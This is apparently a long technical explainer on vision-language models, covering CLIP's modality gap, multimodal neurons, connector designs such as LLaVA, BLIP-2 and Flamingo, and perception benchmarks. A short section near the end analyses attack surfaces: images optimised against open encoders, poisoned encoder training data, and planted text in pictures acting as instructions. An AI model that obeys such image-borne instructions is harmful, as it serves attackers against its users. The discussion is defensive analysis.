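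Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, found a larger gap in an experiment with handwritten digits. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on altered copies of the same pictures. The centres of the encoders' embeddings finished 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, where CLIP's training ends up, and about 0.07 apart at temperatures of 0.09 and above.

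One explanation for the modality gap depends on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Suppose an image's true caption scores 0.30 and a wrong one 0.35. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for this image is about 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. If all the scores move halfway towards their average, the ranking stays the same, but the loss falls to about 2.5. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving the scores closer together. Captions that all get nearly the same score from an image form a tight cluster away from it, which is a modality gap. At a temperature of 0.7, the same mistake adds very little to the loss, so moving the scores closer together does little to reduce it.

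Mismatched pairs help explain the gap between image and text embeddings through their effect on the loss. Liang and colleagues simulated six image-caption pairs, two of which had each image closer to the other's caption. At low temperature, closing the gap raised the loss, but not once they removed the mismatch. Mismatches occur even with good data, because early in training the encoders haven't learned which caption belongs to which image, so most pairs are mismatched. Yaras and colleagues started CLIP from 100 random sets of weights, and the gap grew within the first ten steps every time. It shrinks later as the model learns to match pairs, but CLIP's falling temperature slows this. Under their assumptions, the gap can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/(log t)², where t is training time. By that formula, going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the gap only by a factor of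 four.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues propose that the gap comes from unequal information in images and captions. A photograph usually shows far more than its caption mentions, and one caption may fit many photographs. The experiments with two image encoders suggest that this imbalance isn't necessary for a gap, because both encoders received the same kind of information and their embeddings still separated. But vague captions could widen the gap in CLIP by creating more pairs that no encoder can rank correctly.

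Researchers still disagree about the mathematical cause of the gap. Yi and colleagues prove that the gap closes when the contrastive loss reaches its minimum, even if the embeddings stay in cones. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which the embeddings use only some of the available dimensions. If images and captions collapse into two different subspaces, the angle between those subspaces remains as a gap. Chowers and colleagues reply with simulations in which the embeddings start out spread equally in all directions and a gap still remains after training. In their account, training first flattens the image and caption groups along the line between them, and the gradient then stops moving the groups along that line.

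The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Yi and colleagues describe the best possible arrangement of the embeddings, while Chowers and colleagues describe the path training takes, which may never reach that arrangement. Both accounts involve flattening, one as a condition and the other as a result of training. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) also attributes the gap to the loss rather than to the starting weights. The experiments best support that view, although the loss needs a low temperature to produce a large gap, and the initial cones add to the gap.

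### Why closing the gap can do harm

Shifting the image embeddings towards the caption embeddings after training, or the reverse, can narrow the gap but does not always improve accuracy. Liang and colleagues got small gains with CLIP from both narrowing and widening the gap. Accuracy on satellite images rose from 54.1% to 56.5% with a smaller gap, while accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, rose from 90.1% to 90.8% with a larger one. When Yi and colleagues used a shift that removed most of the gap on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 81.0%.

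Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, worked out why. Let g be the vector from the centre of the texts to the centre of the images. The repair subtracts αg from each image embedding x and adds αg to each label embedding t. Before rescaling to length 1, the new score is

x·t + α x·g − α g·t − α²|g|²

For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between labels. The third doesn't depend on the image, so it adds a fixed amount to each label's score. Suppose g·t is −0.36 for "dog" and −0.40 for "frog". With α at 0.5, which brings the centres together, "dog" gains 0.18 and "frog" gains 0.20 on every image. Any photograph on which "dog" scored less than 0.02 above "frog" is now classified as a frog.

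Across ten datasets, the worst setting turned 33,804 correct answers into wrong ones and only 5,238 wrong answers into correct ones. On average, the five most common wrong labels in a dataset accounted for 67% of the new errors, though this average is inflated because some datasets have only ten labels. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the calculated bonus, the predictions spread out over more labels and accuracy partly recovered on most datasets. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it applies only to the simple shift and to classification.

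Changing the training also gives mixed results. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs in several ways. One method raised the temperature, and another mixed image and text embeddings so that an image competes with other images as well as with captions. The last column shows how often the model ranked a correct caption first.

| Fine-tuning | Gap | ImageNet | Finding the caption |
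|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 51.9% | 75.8% |
| Temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 15.5% | 49.7% |
| 1% mixing | 0.12 | 54.0% | 75.8% |
| 50% mixing | 0.05 | 46.3% | 75.2% |

Accuracy was by far the worst where the gap was smallest, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how useful a model is. The gap may matter more in some tasks than in others. In small models that Yaras and colleagues trained from scratch, a smaller gap was associated with better retrieval of images and captions but had no clear relation to classification accuracy.

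Chowers and colleagues give a different reason to close the gap, which is to make models more robust to small changes in the embeddings. In the drawing with a gap of 10, moving the second caption up by 0.1 reduces its squared distance from the first image from 101 to 99.01. That is less than the right caption's 100, so the first image now gets the wrong caption. With a gap of 1, the same change reduces the squared distance from 2 to 1.81, which is still more than the right caption's 1. They report that moving one group towards the centre of the other made many real models more robust without any loss of accuracy. Their theory assumes that the gap is at right angles to the differences between captions. In that case g·t is the same for every label, and the bonus that Sato and colleagues describe cancels out. The errors in Sato and colleagues' tests suggest that label texts don't always meet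 this condition.

### Neurons for Spider-Man and finance

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder to find out what information the embeddings carry, since the embeddings' positions don't reveal it. A neuron is one unit of the network, and its output, or activation, is a number that rises when the input contains certain features. They mainly studied a mid-sized ResNet version of CLIP.

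Researchers used two main methods to find out what a neuron responds to. Feature visualisation starts from an arbitrary image and uses gradients to change the pixels until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. The result is often a strange collage of whatever the neuron responds to. The second method runs a large collection of real images through the network and selects those with the highest activations. Each method makes up for a weakness of the other, since a synthetic image may look like nothing in particular, and real images may share a feature that the researcher overlooks.

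Some neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond both to pictures of a thing and to related text. Goh and colleagues called these neurons multimodal. One responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to a picture of the word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The text has to appear in the picture, because the image encoder never receives the caption. Since these neurons respond to printed words, a handwritten label can easily mislead CLIP.

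Looking only at the strongest activations can make a neuron seem more specific than it is. For a neuron that responded to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues therefore collected about 650 images across the whole range of activations and sorted them by hand. More than 90% of the images with extremely high activations were related to Trump, but the neuron also responded, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence. In a small sample of 50 neurons, the researchers judged that 76% were interpretable and 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

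The article compares these neurons to some in the human brain. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in a patient that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. This similarity doesn't show that CLIP and the brain work alike. In Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), Feucht points out that CLIP has to extract high-level meaning from images to match them with captions. Feucht also notes that one of the neuroscientists behind the original finding has since come to doubt this line of work. Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neurons" because it could lead people to read too much into the neurons.

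There is better evidence that CLIP uses these neurons. The researchers calculated which ones contribute most to the score of a phrase such as "I feel surprised", and found combinations such as a celebration neuron plus a shock neuron. When they ran a blank image through the encoder and artificially raised the top neuron's activation, the score for the emotion word went up. A classifier using an average of only three neurons per category had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, a high rate for so few neurons, though poor for a classifier.

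### From neurons to directions

Some concepts have no neuron of their own. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often identify which of their photographs were taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and the ability didn't break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suspected that the network represents the city as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, or in some more complicated way.

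The dot product x·d measures how strongly an embedding x points in a direction d. A single neuron is the special case in which d has only one nonzero entry. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to find the meaningful ones. If they already have a concept in mind, they can train a linear classifier on labelled examples and use its weights as the direction, but this method can't find concepts they haven't thought to look for.

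Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have since applied to CLIP as well as to language models, don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is a strength of zero or more that depends on the image. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. The dictionary usually has more directions than the embedding has dimensions. Researchers then inspect the images with the highest strength for each direction, as Goh and colleagues did for neurons.

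A sparse autoencoder can find a concept spread over many neurons. It can also separate the meanings of a single neuron, such as one in CLIP that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. When it is applied to the final embedding, a researcher can also see which directions raised the matching score, because a direction d_k with activation f_k contributes f_k (d_k·y) to the dot product with a text embedding y.

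People still have to interpret the results, naming the directions after looking at examples. The reconstruction is never exact, and the part it misses may matter. The size of the dictionary also affects how finely it divides concepts. Feucht and Bau mention a similar problem in language models, where a small model may have one neuron for capital letters while a larger one has separate neurons for acronyms, programming constants and shouted text.

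### What a high matching score means

Matching scores can rank a supplied set of texts for one image, but the gap makes scores for different kinds of pairs not comparable. Yi and colleagues found that two images or two texts typically score higher together than an image and a text do. A search program that ranks pictures and documents together by similarity to a typed query would therefore tend to put documents first, even when a picture fits better. Some texts also score relatively high with almost any image, so it helps to compare a score with the same text's average over many images.

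Two images can score high mostly because they have the same layout. Goh and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.98 between images of two words printed in black on white. After they subtracted the average embedding of 10,000 printed words, the cosine for nearly the same pair was 0.52.

A high score is also not enough to tell what in the picture produced it. A photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and a sign that reads "spider" can all activate the same neuron and raise the score for "a spider", although only the photograph shows an actual spider.

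## How a language model is given sight

CLIP can only rank texts that someone supplies, and no list of answers covers every question people might ask about a photograph. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to build models that generate text about images. A language model can write an answer to any question, but it accepts only tokens as input. Most VLMs therefore join an image encoder to a language model through a connector, a set of trained layers that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use.

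The resulting model can be much worse than CLIP at matching images with captions. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAFe*, tested this using embeddings from inside a VLM with 7 billion parameters. The VLM ranked a correct caption first for 14.5% of the images, compared with 58.4% for CLIP. After they fine-tuned the VLM with both a contrastive loss and next-token prediction, it reached 64.6% and could still generate text.

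### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, has one of the simplest designs. It connects CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open chatbot model. An improved version, LLaVA-1.5, followed in the same year. It processes a photograph and a question like this:

1. The software fits the photograph into a square of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14. Since 336 / 14 = 24, there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
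2. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each patch. LLaVA-1.5 uses these 576 vectors instead of the class token, as *Imp* (2024) explains.
3. The connector converts each patch vector into a visual token, a vector with as many entries as the embedding of a word.
4. The software puts the 576 visual tokens into one sequence with the tokens of the question. If the question has 20 tokens, the image makes up about 97% of the input.
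5. The language model writes the answer token by token, as it would for a text-only question.

In the original LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix W, so a patch vector z becomes the visual token h = Wz. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a non-linear function between them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | image, question) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

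Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. Every factor is conditioned on the image, so the image can influence each word. But every factor is also conditioned on the earlier words of the answer, and a language model can often predict the next word from those alone.

A visual token can be any point in the embedding space and doesn't stand for a particular word, whereas a text token comes from a fixed vocabulary. A slight change to the pixels shifts the visual tokens slightly, and gradients can pass from the answer back to the image.

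### The two usual training stages

The first stage trains the connector to produce vectors that the language model can use. Liu and colleagues trained the model on 595,000 captioned images to predict each caption from its image. They froze the encoder and the language model, so training changed only the matrix W.

The second stage trains the model to follow instructions about images. Few suitable examples existed, so Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write them. For each photograph, GPT-4 received human-written captions and the coordinates of the objects, and wrote questions and answers as if it could see the picture. The resulting 158,000 examples were conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that require reasoning. Some answers may contain details plausible given the captions but not in the photograph. The researchers trained the connector and the language model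 on these examples and kept the encoder frozen.

This kind of training takes little compute because it starts with an encoder and a language model that are already trained. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-1.5 in about 26 hours on eight graphics processors.

The examples in the second training stage strongly affect how the model answers. The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes-no questions because its training data included few such questions. Adding a standard set of short questions and answers raised its score on a yes-no test of perception from 810 to 1,197. A later switch to the two-layer connector added only 31 points.

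### Querying networks and cross-attention

LLaVA passes every patch vector on to the language model. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, instead trained a network of 188 million parameters, the Q-Former, to extract a short summary. It has 32 learned vectors called queries, which collect information from the patches through attention. From each patch vector, the network computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. A query q then takes a weighted average of the values:

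output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in q. The weights come from a softmax, as in CLIP's loss, so patches whose keys best match the query get the largest weights.

For a 224-pixel image, CLIP's large encoder produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, one for each of the 256 patches and one for the class token. The Q-Former reduces these to 32 vectors of 768 numbers, less than a tenth as many numbers in total. Its output stays the same size at higher image resolutions.

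BLIP-2 also has two training stages, but neither changes the encoder or the language model. In the first, the Q-Former learns to match images with captions, to write captions using only what its queries extract from the image, and to judge whether an image and a text belong together. In the second, a linear layer passes the summary to the language model, and training continues on text prediction. So the Q-Former learns to keep what helps with captions and may drop details that captions rarely mention. In BLIP-2's basic form, only the language model receives the question, so the summary is the same whatever the user asks.

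Flamingo, from Google's DeepMind, doesn't put visual tokens into the text sequence at all. A network much like the Q-Former reduces each image to 64 visual tokens. Between the layers of a frozen language model, Alayrac and colleagues inserted new layers in which each text token collects information from those visual tokens. This is cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image. A gate controls how much the result c changes the vector x of a text token:

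x′ = x + tanh(α) c

Training starts with α at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers have no effect at first, and the model behaves exactly like the original language model. If training raises α to 0.5, the model adds 46% of c. Starting α at 0 made training more stable.

| Model | Visual tokens per image | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | Connector, then also the language model | Image encoder |
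| BLIP-2 | 32 | Q-Former and a linear layer | Image encoder and language model |
| Flamingo | 64 | Network that produces the visual tokens, and the cross-attention layers | Image encoder and language model |

Flamingo was trained on 43 million web pages with the images in their original places among the text, as well as on captioned images and videos. It can therefore learn a task from examples in its input. Its accuracy on a common test of questions about photographs rose from 56.3% with no example images to 67.6% with 32.

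The published scores don't settle which design is best. BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on the same test without examples, compared with 56.3% for Flamingo, although Flamingo had 54 times as many trained parameters. On questions that require outside knowledge, Flamingo scored 50.6% and BLIP-2 45.9%. Li and colleagues suspect that Flamingo's much larger language model contained more knowledge. On questions about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.3% and BLIP-2 42.5%. BLIP-2's small summary of each image may have reduced its accuracy, but LLaVA-1.5 also used larger images and was trained on examples of reading.

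### Chameleon and other models trained on mixed data

The designs above add vision to a language model that has already learned from text. Meta's Chameleon learned from images and text together from the start. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes how Chameleon turns a 512-pixel square image into 1,024 discrete tokens, each one of 8,192 codes in the same vocabulary as the text tokens. One transformer then learns to predict the next token over about 10 trillion tokens of mixed data. Because it predicts image tokens as well as text, Chameleon can also generate pictures.

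The codes compress an image heavily. Each is one of 8,192 possible codes and takes 13 bits, so 1,024 codes take up about 1,700 bytes, compared with about 786,000 for the raw pixels. A learned code can describe common patterns efficiently, but it is likely to reproduce small print and other unusual details less accurately.

A model trained on mixed data can still have a separate image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls all the models in the open Gemma 4 family "natively multimodal", but all except one have a separate image encoder, which stayed frozen during pretraining. The term therefore doesn't specify how pixels enter the model.

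### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4V

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company trained GPT-4V the same way as GPT-4 and finished in 2022. The model first learned to predict the next word in documents, using text and images from the internet and from licensed sources. OpenAI then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Early access to GPT-4V began in March 2023. One of the first partners was Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind people and people with low vision. It tested a tool that describes photographs from a user's phone, at first with nearly 200 people. By September it had 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. More than a thousand other early users tried GPT-4V over three months. OpenAI released it broadly on 25 September 2023, after tests that included jailbreaks and questions about people in photographs.

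OpenAI did not publish GPT-4V's architecture. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) names eight people who worked on the model but doesn't describe its design. One of them, Alec Radford, was the lead author of the CLIP paper, but that is not evidence that GPT-4V contains CLIP. Next-word prediction on text and images is compatible with a connector like LLaVA's, cross-attention, discrete image tokens and other designs, so it is wrong to describe GPT-4V as "CLIP plus GPT-4".

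Developers of closed models generally publish much less about their encoders and connectors than developers of open ones do, so researchers who want to study what happens inside a VLM have to work with models whose weights are public.

### Encoders and resolution in newer open models

Many newer open models still have an encoder, a connector and a language model, but developers differ on whether to keep training the encoder. The table draws on descriptions from *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and Google DeepMind.

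| Model | Image encoder | Encoder during training of the VLM | Image input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP | Frozen | 896 × 896 pixels, 4,096 encoder outputs |
| InternVL3-14B | InternViT | Trained | 448 × 448 pixels, 256 tokens |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2 | Frozen at first, then trained | Variable size |
| Gemma 4, most versions | Vision Transformer | Frozen | Variable shape, up to 1,120 tokens |
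| Gemma 4 12B | None | | Patches of 48 × 48 pixels |

Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how much the training has grown since LLaVA. The first stage trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens. Three more stages train the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens, with progressively longer inputs. The model then goes through fine-tuning on worked reasoning, learning from stronger models, and reinforcement learning.

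Qwen3-VL's connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, so a grid of 576 patches would become 144 tokens. The model also uses a method called DeepStack, which adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. DeepStack is meant to preserve fine visual information that the encoder's last layer may have lost. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) reports that in a test on another model, DeepStack sped up training but did not meaningfully improve benchmark scores.

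Image resolution matters most when a model has to read text in an image. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* compares versions of SigLIP 2 connected to language models. One version, which takes 512-pixel images split into 1,024 patches, scored 26.2% on questions about documents. A version with the same model size, which takes 224-pixel images split into 256 patches, scored 15.7%. On general questions about photographs, the two scored almost the same, at 67.5% and 66.9%.

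Some VLMs split a large picture into tiles and encode each one separately. Liu and colleagues tried this with a version of LLaVA-1.5, adding a reduced copy of the whole picture to give the model an overview. Four tiles of 336 × 336 pixels and the reduced copy, at 576 visual tokens each, would take 2,880 tokens in total.

A model can also get more detail by cropping the image while it works on the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could crop, enlarge and rotate images as part of its reasoning. Suppose a road sign measures 28 by 28 pixels in a 336-pixel image and covers about four patches. If the software cuts out an 84-pixel square around the sign and enlarges it to 336 pixels, the sign covers about 64 patches. Cropping helps only if the model picks the right area, and it helps most if the original photograph had a higher resolution than the encoder's input.

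Gemma 4 and some versions of Qwen3-VL can write out their reasoning before they answer. The models can use the visual tokens again as they write, but written reasoning alone can't recover visual detail that those tokens don't contain.

### Removing the encoder

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no image encoder. It multiplies the raw pixels of each patch by one large matrix, adds information about the patch's position and passes the result to the language model. It divides a 336-pixel square into 49 patches, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5, though each patch supplies 6,912 numbers. Google DeepMind trained this model from scratch. Its scores on most image tests fall between those of smaller and larger Gemma 4 models with encoders, so they don't show how much the encoder matters.

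The early layers of Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate image encoder, seem to do the encoder's job. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained linear classifiers on the visual tokens at each layer of several models to distinguish 31 kinds of object. In Gemma 4 12B, accuracy rose from 8.4% at the input to 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, accuracy was already 94.2% at the language model's input.

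The same researchers added strong noise to Gemma 4 12B's visual tokens at one layer at a time and asked the model whether the pictured thing was alive. The noise ruined the answers at any layer up to about the 23rd but had no effect on accuracy after that. By the middle of the network, the information needed for this simple question had apparently moved from the visual tokens to the text tokens.

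Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, tested whether models benefit from having an encoder. They trained every model from scratch on the same data with the same total computing budget, which included any pretraining of the encoder. An encoder trained together with the language model, as Kimi K3's was, did as well as one pretrained separately. Models without an encoder answered questions about images less accurately, especially questions about text and charts. Enlarging the language model by the encoder's parameter count didn't make up the difference in accuracy. But layers reserved for visual tokens worked about as well inside the language model as in a separate encoder.

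*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) seems to give more support to pretraining. After training on 4 trillion tokens, the model with built-in image input averaged about 38 on tests with images, while a version with a pretrained encoder averaged 45.3. Their scores on text were almost the same. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of having a full encoder, and Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the second matters more.

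The kind of pretraining may also matter. The developers of STEP3-VL-10B compared an encoder already trained to match language with DINOv3, which learned from images alone. DINOv3 was excellent at purely visual tasks, but the VLM learned more slowly with it. Brown and colleagues found no such disadvantage, though they used a different image-only encoder and kept training it with the language model.

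### How the designs could pass on failures

A frozen CLIP encoder limits any model built on it. If two pictures produce nearly the same patch vectors, the language model gets nearly the same input for both and can't tell them apart, however well it reasons. The VLM could also inherit CLIP's strong response to printed words, or a weakness planted in CLIP's training data. Because anyone can download the weights of CLIP or SigLIP, an attacker can optimise an image against the encoder without access to the language model. Training the encoder further, as in Qwen3-VL, changes its weights and may make such attacks less effective, but it doesn't necessarily prevent them.

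BLIP-2 and Flamingo could lose small details when they compress an image to a few dozen vectors. Their frozen language models also keep the associations they learned from text, and may rely on them when the visual information is weak. LLaVA's second training stage changes the language model, which could weaken refusals it learned earlier. None of the three kinds of example in the original LLaVA data was designed to teach refusal.

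Chameleon's codes make it harder for an attacker to find optimised pixel changes. The model picks one of 8,192 codes for each image token, so a slight change to the pixels often has no effect until it abruptly switches a code. Ordinary gradients don't pass through that choice, so an attacker would need to approximate them. Gemma 4 12B doesn't have this obstacle, because a single matrix connects the pixels to the language model. It can't inherit the flaws of a pretrained encoder, but it could have trouble with small text if Brown and colleagues' results apply to it.

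In all these designs, the same layers process information from the image and the user's request, so words in a picture can act as instructions. A model that crops and enlarges images may also read planted text that would otherwise be too small. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4V's architecture, so outsiders can't trace a failure to a particular component and can only test how the model responds to images, including ones optimised against open models.

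## What the models fail to see, and what they make up

A VLM may answer that a clock in a photograph shows ten past ten when it shows twenty past four. The image encoder may have produced almost the same vectors as it would for any other time. Or the vectors may record where the hands are, but the language model did not use that information. Or the model may have answered with a common time, since clocks in advertisements usually show ten past ten. All of these errors can occur without an attacker, and the wrong answer looks the same in each case. Researchers tell them apart by training small classifiers on the encoder's output, or by asking the same question without the picture.

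### Word order and the contrastive loss

CLIP's training does little to make it encode who does what to whom, because captions that differ only in word order rarely appear in the same batch. Suppose a text encoder gives "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" the same embedding. If both captions appear in one batch, they score equally for a photograph of a dog chasing a cat. The correct caption then gets at most half the probability, so the image-to-caption loss for this photograph is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. If that happened to one image in 10,000, the average loss would rise by only about 0.00007. Likewise, the loss would fall very little if the image encoder recorded which animal is in front.

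Winoground, a test from 2022, measures this weakness. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes Winoground's 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that differ very little, and notes that the set is small and covers few subjects. A model scores all four combinations of image and caption. *BEiTScore* (2026) explains that the text score counts how often the model picks the right caption for an image, the image score how often it picks the right image for a caption, and the group score how often it gets everything in an example right. The group score requires both true pairs to outscore both false ones, which random scores would do one time in six, or 16.7% of the time.

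The models tested in 2022 were close to chance, while people score 85.5%. According to *Test-Time Matching* (2025), the best earlier result was 58.75%, from GPT-4V with elaborate prompting. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) raised the best open-source result to 66.0% by breaking each caption down into objects and relations. Not all the remaining errors concern word order, because some pictures are hard to make out and some captions are ambiguous.

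*Test-Time Matching* also argues that the group score understates models' ability, and proposes scoring the matching as a whole. Two images and two captions can be paired in only two ways, so chance accuracy rises to 50%. A model can then get credit even if one false pair scores higher than one of the true pairs. This is a fair measure of the information in the scores, but it relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the images, which someone searching a photo collection doesn't know.

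A larger test, ARO, has over 50,000 cases covering attributes, relations and word order. It showed that contrastive models treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words. BLIP, a predecessor of BLIP-2, ranked "the grass is eating the horse" above the correct caption with 81% confidence.

SugarCrepe, another test, argues that many of ARO's false captions are easy to spot without the image. A text-only model can reject the caption about the grass because grass doesn't eat. SugarCrepe's false captions, which a language model wrote using seven kinds of edit, are fluent enough that text-only models score at chance. The objection casts more doubt on good ARO scores than on bad ones. A model can do well on ARO just by preferring sensible English, but BLIP chose the false caption even though the wording gave it away.

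### Images that CLIP places together

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for visual details that CLIP's image encoder loses. They searched two large image collections for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. Two photographs of a dog might form such a pair if the dog faces left in one and right in the other.

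The researchers inspected 150 of these pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as which way the dog is facing. They called the benchmark MMVP, for Multimodal Visual Patterns. A VLM gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, but a model can do worse than chance by answering "left" for both images, which earns no credit.

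| | MMVP score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Original LLaVA, 336-pixel images | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7% |
| GPT-4V and Gemini | above 25% |
| People | 95.7% of single questions |

GPT-4V still trailed people by more than 50 points. The human score counts single questions rather than pairs, so it is slightly higher than a score for pairs would be. If people's mistakes were independent, they would answer both questions correctly in about 92% of pairs.

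Tong and colleagues then had GPT-4 sort the differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, colour and viewpoint, and tested whether bigger CLIP-type models handle them better. OpenAI's CLIP matched 19.3% of image pairs with their descriptions, SigLIP 37.8%, and the best model, DFN, 39.3%. More data and larger networks helped with colour and the state of objects, but barely helped with the other seven patterns. Each pattern had only 15 pairs, so one pair shifts a model's score for that pattern by almost 7 points.

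LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use a CLIP-type encoder, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. Tong and colleagues concluded that the encoder's weaknesses pass to the VLM. But nine patterns are a small sample for a correlation, and some patterns may be harder for any system. The team also chose the pairs because CLIP confuses them, so MMVP shows that such errors exist but not how common they are in ordinary photographs.

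### Scores of the 2026 models

The strongest models have since improved a great deal on such questions. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in September 2026. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 with the human scores that the benchmarks' developers reported.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising things | 77.0 | 71.5 | 98.9 |
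| Telling fine differences | 86.1 | 70.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6 | 94.0 |
| Spatial relations in a flat image | 96.0 | 79.3 | 95.8 |
| Spatial relations in 3D or across views | 89.6 | 75.2 | 94.1 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |

GPT-6 Astra matches people at reading and at two-dimensional spatial relations, which include some of the patterns CLIP failed on. It is still well behind them at recognition and counting.

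Su, Lin and colleagues reported much lower scores in *HumanSightBench* (November 2026). They collected 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, and removed those that a model could answer from the text alone. GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three tries was right. It did best on fine differences, with 83.4%. No model got above 27.5% on counting questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold.

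GPT-6 Astra's two counting scores, 82.7% and 27.5%, differ so much largely because Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered. Similarly, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, counted correctly 62.4% of the time on PerceptionBench, according to the September leaderboard in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), but only 10.7% on HumanSightBench, with three tries. A user with ordinary pictures should expect results closer to the higher figures. The lower ones show that people can still easily find things to count that every model gets wrong, and a user has no simple way to recognise those pictures in advance.

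### Details that reach the language model but not the answer

Tong and colleagues blamed the encoder, but later studies have mostly blamed the language model, based on evidence from probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a network's internal vectors. If a probe can predict the number of objects from the encoder's output, that output still contains the information.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) showed VLMs two circles and asked whether they overlapped. The models often got it wrong when the gap was small, but probes on CLIP and SigLIP features could recover the answer.

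Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, placed probes at several points in the same model. These are their results for a version of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories of object | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
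| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

Training on labelled examples of the task may give a probe an unfair advantage. But the probe on the language model's output had the same training and scored only 30.0% on breeds and species, so most of that information does become hard to recover as it passes through the language model. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds, so the language model had little opportunity to learn how the visual tokens for a beagle relate to the word "beagle".

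Spatial relations were the exception, since the probes on the encoder did poorly and the written answers were better, which supports Tong and colleagues. This result is less certain than the others, because Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of all patches before training the probe, and averaging can obscure where things are in the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) also used averaged features, and it cautions that a failed probe on them doesn't prove that the information is missing.

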